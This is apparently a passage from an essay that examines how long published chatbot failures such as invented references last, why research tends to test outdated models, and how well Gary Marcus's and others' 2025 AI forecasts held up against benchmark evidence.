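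Another early test also found that chatbots often invented references. Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, gave three chatbots the inclusion criteria of 11 published reviews, on subjects such as shoulder injuries, and asked for the relevant papers. They counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. The rate was 39.6% for GPT-3.5, 28.6% for GPT-4 and 91.4% for Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Even the real references were seldom papers that the original reviews had included. Only 13 of GPT-3.5's 139 suggestions matched one, so eliminating invented references would have fixed only part of the problem.

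The threshold for "expired" is also lenient when the original rate is this high. A fifth of 55% is 11%, so the finding would count as expired even if newer models still invented one reference in nine. A lawyer or editor would not accept that rate, though newer models do much better.

The rates also don't always fall steadily. In Liu and colleagues' test of free ChatGPT, about 25% of legal citations from the oldest models were false, compared with 1.2% from GPT-4o and 6.6% from GPT-5.1. Under Queen and Zou's rule, the failure would have expired with GPT-4o, when the rate was 5% of its original level, and returned with GPT-5.1, when it was 26% of that level, but a straight line through the three points would hide this rise.

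Meanwhile, Zhao and colleagues found that invented references were still increasing in print. A failure can disappear from the best models while the harm it causes keeps growing, because many people use other models and journals publish slowly.

### What the 44% leaves out

Queen and Zou report that within 15 months of publication, most of the findings they tested no longer held or had become much weaker. Губайловский writes that the effects that disappeared lasted about 16 months on average. The shortest-lived effect, reasoning for too long about simple arithmetic, was gone after a month and a half, while a stereotype of Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

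The 16-month average understates how long a typical finding lasts, because it covers only the findings that have already expired and leaves out the 28 that have not. Findings from 2025 lower it further, since any that have expired did so quickly. Губайловский's article also shows about 60% of the failures still visible two years after publication. If findings expired at a constant rate, half of them would last longer than about 2.7 years (2 × ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.6). This estimate is rough, but it is a better guide to how long to wait before assuming that a published failure has gone.

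Choosing widely cited findings probably also makes failures look shorter-lived. Developers read widely cited papers and can work on the faults they describe, but people at OpenAI may never have heard of a fault described in a little-read conference paper. Striking results also attract citations, and some are striking partly by luck, so repeating those experiments would tend to show a smaller effect even on the original model.

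A 2026 model may have been trained on a question from a famous 2023 paper, along with the paper's explanation of the right answer. The model could then pass the old test but fail a new one of the same kind. Changing the names and numbers in the question, as *GSM-Symbolic* did with school arithmetic, would help show whether the model can solve that kind of problem or has only memorized the answer.

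The fitted line describes the trend across the whole panel, so a finding can count as expired while the effect is still strong in some models. People whose employers provide one of those models still face the failure.

The study also records when old failures disappear but not how many new ones appear. The car wash question, for example, spread in early 2026, after the last of the 50 findings was published. A new list of 2026 models' failures would include some that this one could not. The 44% is good evidence that particular complaints go out of date, but it can't show whether models fail in fewer ways overall.

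### Old models in new papers

Published research on chatbots is usually about old ones. In 69% of the 2026 evaluations that *When Technology Outruns Science* examined, even the newest model tested was at least a year old. Where that model had an identifiable successor, the successor had already been released in 97% of cases.

Peer review is only part of the reason published studies often test outdated models. For about four in five journal articles published after the tested model's successor was released, the successor was already out when the journal received the manuscript. Preprints test much newer models, with a median age of 218 days compared with about 505 for journal articles, so Turner advises researchers to post their work before review. As an example of the lag, he cites an April 2026 paper which reported that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on some kinds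 of exam question, but which had tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 records, shows that the delay between a model's release and the publication of results about it varies widely. A December 2025 preprint on financial analysts' exams included a model released about 21 days earlier. A February 2026 journal article on teaching assistants for engineering students used GPT-4o, which had been released about 634 days earlier. A reader who saw only the publication dates would assume that both papers covered the same generation of models.

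Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) uses the example of an Oxford study which found that AI often gave people wrong health advice. The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose had objected that its participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all of which were outdated by then. His objection is fair, but someone would have to repeat the test to show that newer models give better advice. Axios reports that much of the trouble came from how people asked their questions, which a new release might not change. *When Technology Outruns Science* also warns that the existence of a newer model doesn't prove it performs better on the same task.

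Independent research is slow, but the quicker alternative is to rely on the companies. The law professor Julia Powles told Axios that the only checks on the development of these systems are internal to the firms. Reiter (2026), in *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting*, suggests that slow research can stay relevant if it looks for problems that all the tested models share. Such problems may be generic, and are therefore more likely to affect later models, whereas a ranking of the models will probably be obsolete before anyone reads it.

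### Sixteen out of seventeen

Marcus explained his good marks briefly. He said that GPT-5 was "underwhelming" and had not solved hallucinations, that language models still weren't reliable, and that agents had not become reliable despite the hype. None of these reasons includes a failure rate, and the standard is easy to meet because a problem can become ten times rarer and still be unsolved.

The evidence from 2025 supports all three lines, and these faults clearly still mattered at the end of the year. OpenAI's o3 confabulated about public figures twice as often as its predecessor. Commercial models did badly on Olympiad proofs and made mistakes on puzzles with simple rules. METR estimated that GPT-5 would fail one time in five on software tasks that take an expert 25 minutes.

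The forecast could hardly have failed. "Continue to haunt" sets no rate, so a model that made one serious mistake a week in a hospital might satisfy it. The predictions also overlap. A system that confabulates or reasons badly is unreliable by definition, so the prediction about reliability was bound to come true if either of the others did. A fourth, on agents being "far from reliable", covers much of the same ground. Merging the four would leave fewer separate successes, though it would barely change Marcus's percentage (from 16 out of 17 to 13 out of 14, if his one miss was elsewhere). Nine of the seventeen high-confidence predictions in his list are that something will "continue", which is usually likely to be right over a single year.

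One way to measure the value of a correct forecast is to compare the forecaster's probability, p, with the probability that everyone else gave to the same event, q:

credit = ln(p ÷ q)

Marcus gave no probabilities, but suppose "high confidence" meant 99%. He would score 0.04 if other people had put the chance of continued hallucinations at 95%, and 0.68, about 17 times as much, if they had put it at 50%. His score therefore depends mainly on what other people expected at New Year 2025, and there is no good record of that for these three lines.

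Marcus had announced that the forecasting site Metaculus would set up a page for his predictions, which might have supplied one. On Metaculus, *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts* lists twelve questions, but at least ten are about his other predictions, such as those on radiologists, driverless cars and copyright lawsuits. Vague wording alone doesn't explain which predictions Metaculus chose, because it did ask whether companies' adoption of AI would be "tentative".

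Outside judges have given him mixed reviews. *2025 in AI predictions* scored twelve forecasts about 2025 by various people, and Marcus's was the only one it marked simply as correct. That was his prediction that no system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, which had a number and a deadline. The creator of a small play-money market, Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, calls Marcus's scoring of his own 2024 predictions "somewhat debatable" and plans to go by general consensus instead. (The creator is also reluctant to let a language model decide whether language models still hallucinate.)

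That market includes a longer-range version of the forecast, that "pure" language models will still hallucinate in 2029, which traders gave a 67% chance. If a single error were enough to confirm it, the figure should be close to 100%, so some traders presumably expect the judge to consider how often the models hallucinate.

### What the optimists said

Marcus's forecast looks better when compared with the ones it opposed. Mustafa Suleyman said in 2023 that hallucinations would be largely eliminated by 2025. That same year, Sam Altman said the problem would be much improved within a year and a half or two years, and that people would no longer be talking about it by then. Marcus introduced his list by quoting Elon Musk's April 2024 guess that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025.

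Suleyman could have claimed success on Vectara's short summaries, where the best models had error rates below 1% in early 2025. But several leading models did far worse on the longer documents that Vectara introduced in November, and error rates on closed-book questions were higher still. Errors had not been "largely eliminated" for anyone who used a chatbot to look up obscure facts.

Altman predicted "a much better place," which was a fair description of invented citations by mid-2024, when few of free ChatGPT's legal citations were false. He also predicted that people would stop talking about the problem, but they did not, and courts recorded hundreds of new cases in 2025.

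A failure can be largely eliminated from the best models and still affect their users. Suleyman and Marcus seemed to hold opposite views, but neither had specified a failure rate, so each could cite some of the same evidence.

Bolder forecasts about what AI would achieve in 2025 mostly failed. *2025 in AI predictions* judged Musk's "mostly false". Aidan McLau had given a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. None did. A computer-checked proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November 2026, made by Levent Alpöge with Claude. The review notes that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to be those who expect a lot from AI. Beating them is therefore weaker evidence of foresight than beating the average informed person. Still, Suleyman and Altman were running AI companies when they spoke, and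 customers may have planned around what they said.

### A forecast that could have failed

Marcus could have made the line on confabulation testable with a benchmark that already existed when he wrote:

> On 31 December 2025, no model on general sale will answer at least 40% of SimpleQA's questions correctly while answering fewer than 10% wrongly, closed-book and with one attempt at each question.

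The 40% minimum rules out a model that declines nearly every question. The 10% limit is fairly lenient, since it allows more than 400 wrong answers on the whole test.

Judging by Kalai and colleagues' results, the forecast would have held comfortably for four leading models of 2025. Gemini 3 Pro did best but still got 28% wrong, and the other three got at least 30% wrong.

The sharper version of the forecast would have failed without the words "one attempt". When Gemini 3 Pro answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed, it got 61% right and 9% wrong. So by the end of 2025 a customer could have used a few lines of code to bring a commercial model's confabulation below the stated limit. A forecaster at the start of the year could not have known whether the sharper version would come true, so it would have deserved more credit for doing so.

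The best available figures for 2026 come from AA-Omniscience, a different and harder test. None of the 36 models in its first ranking, in November 2025, got 40% of the answers right. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon got at least 45% right and at most 2.3% wrong, which meets both targets. Claude Fable 5.2, with 79% right and 12% wrong, narrowly missed the second target. If the forecast had been renewed for another year and applied to this test, it would have been false by December 2026.

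These limits were chosen with hindsight, and small changes to them would alter the result. If the model had to get half the questions right, the published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon would not show whether it passed. If it could get 15% wrong, Fable 5.2 would pass easily. The choice of test matters even more. GPT-4o invented 1.2% of its citations in a legal test, so a forecast that every chatbot would go on inventing a tenth of its citations might have been wrong on the day Marcus published his list.

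Marcus did not repeat the three predictions for 2026. His new list covers artificial general intelligence, household robots, new research approaches, the financial bubble and a political backlash, but not hallucinations, reasoning or reliability. He predicted that this list would do less well than the old one because the field had become more open to ideas other than language models.
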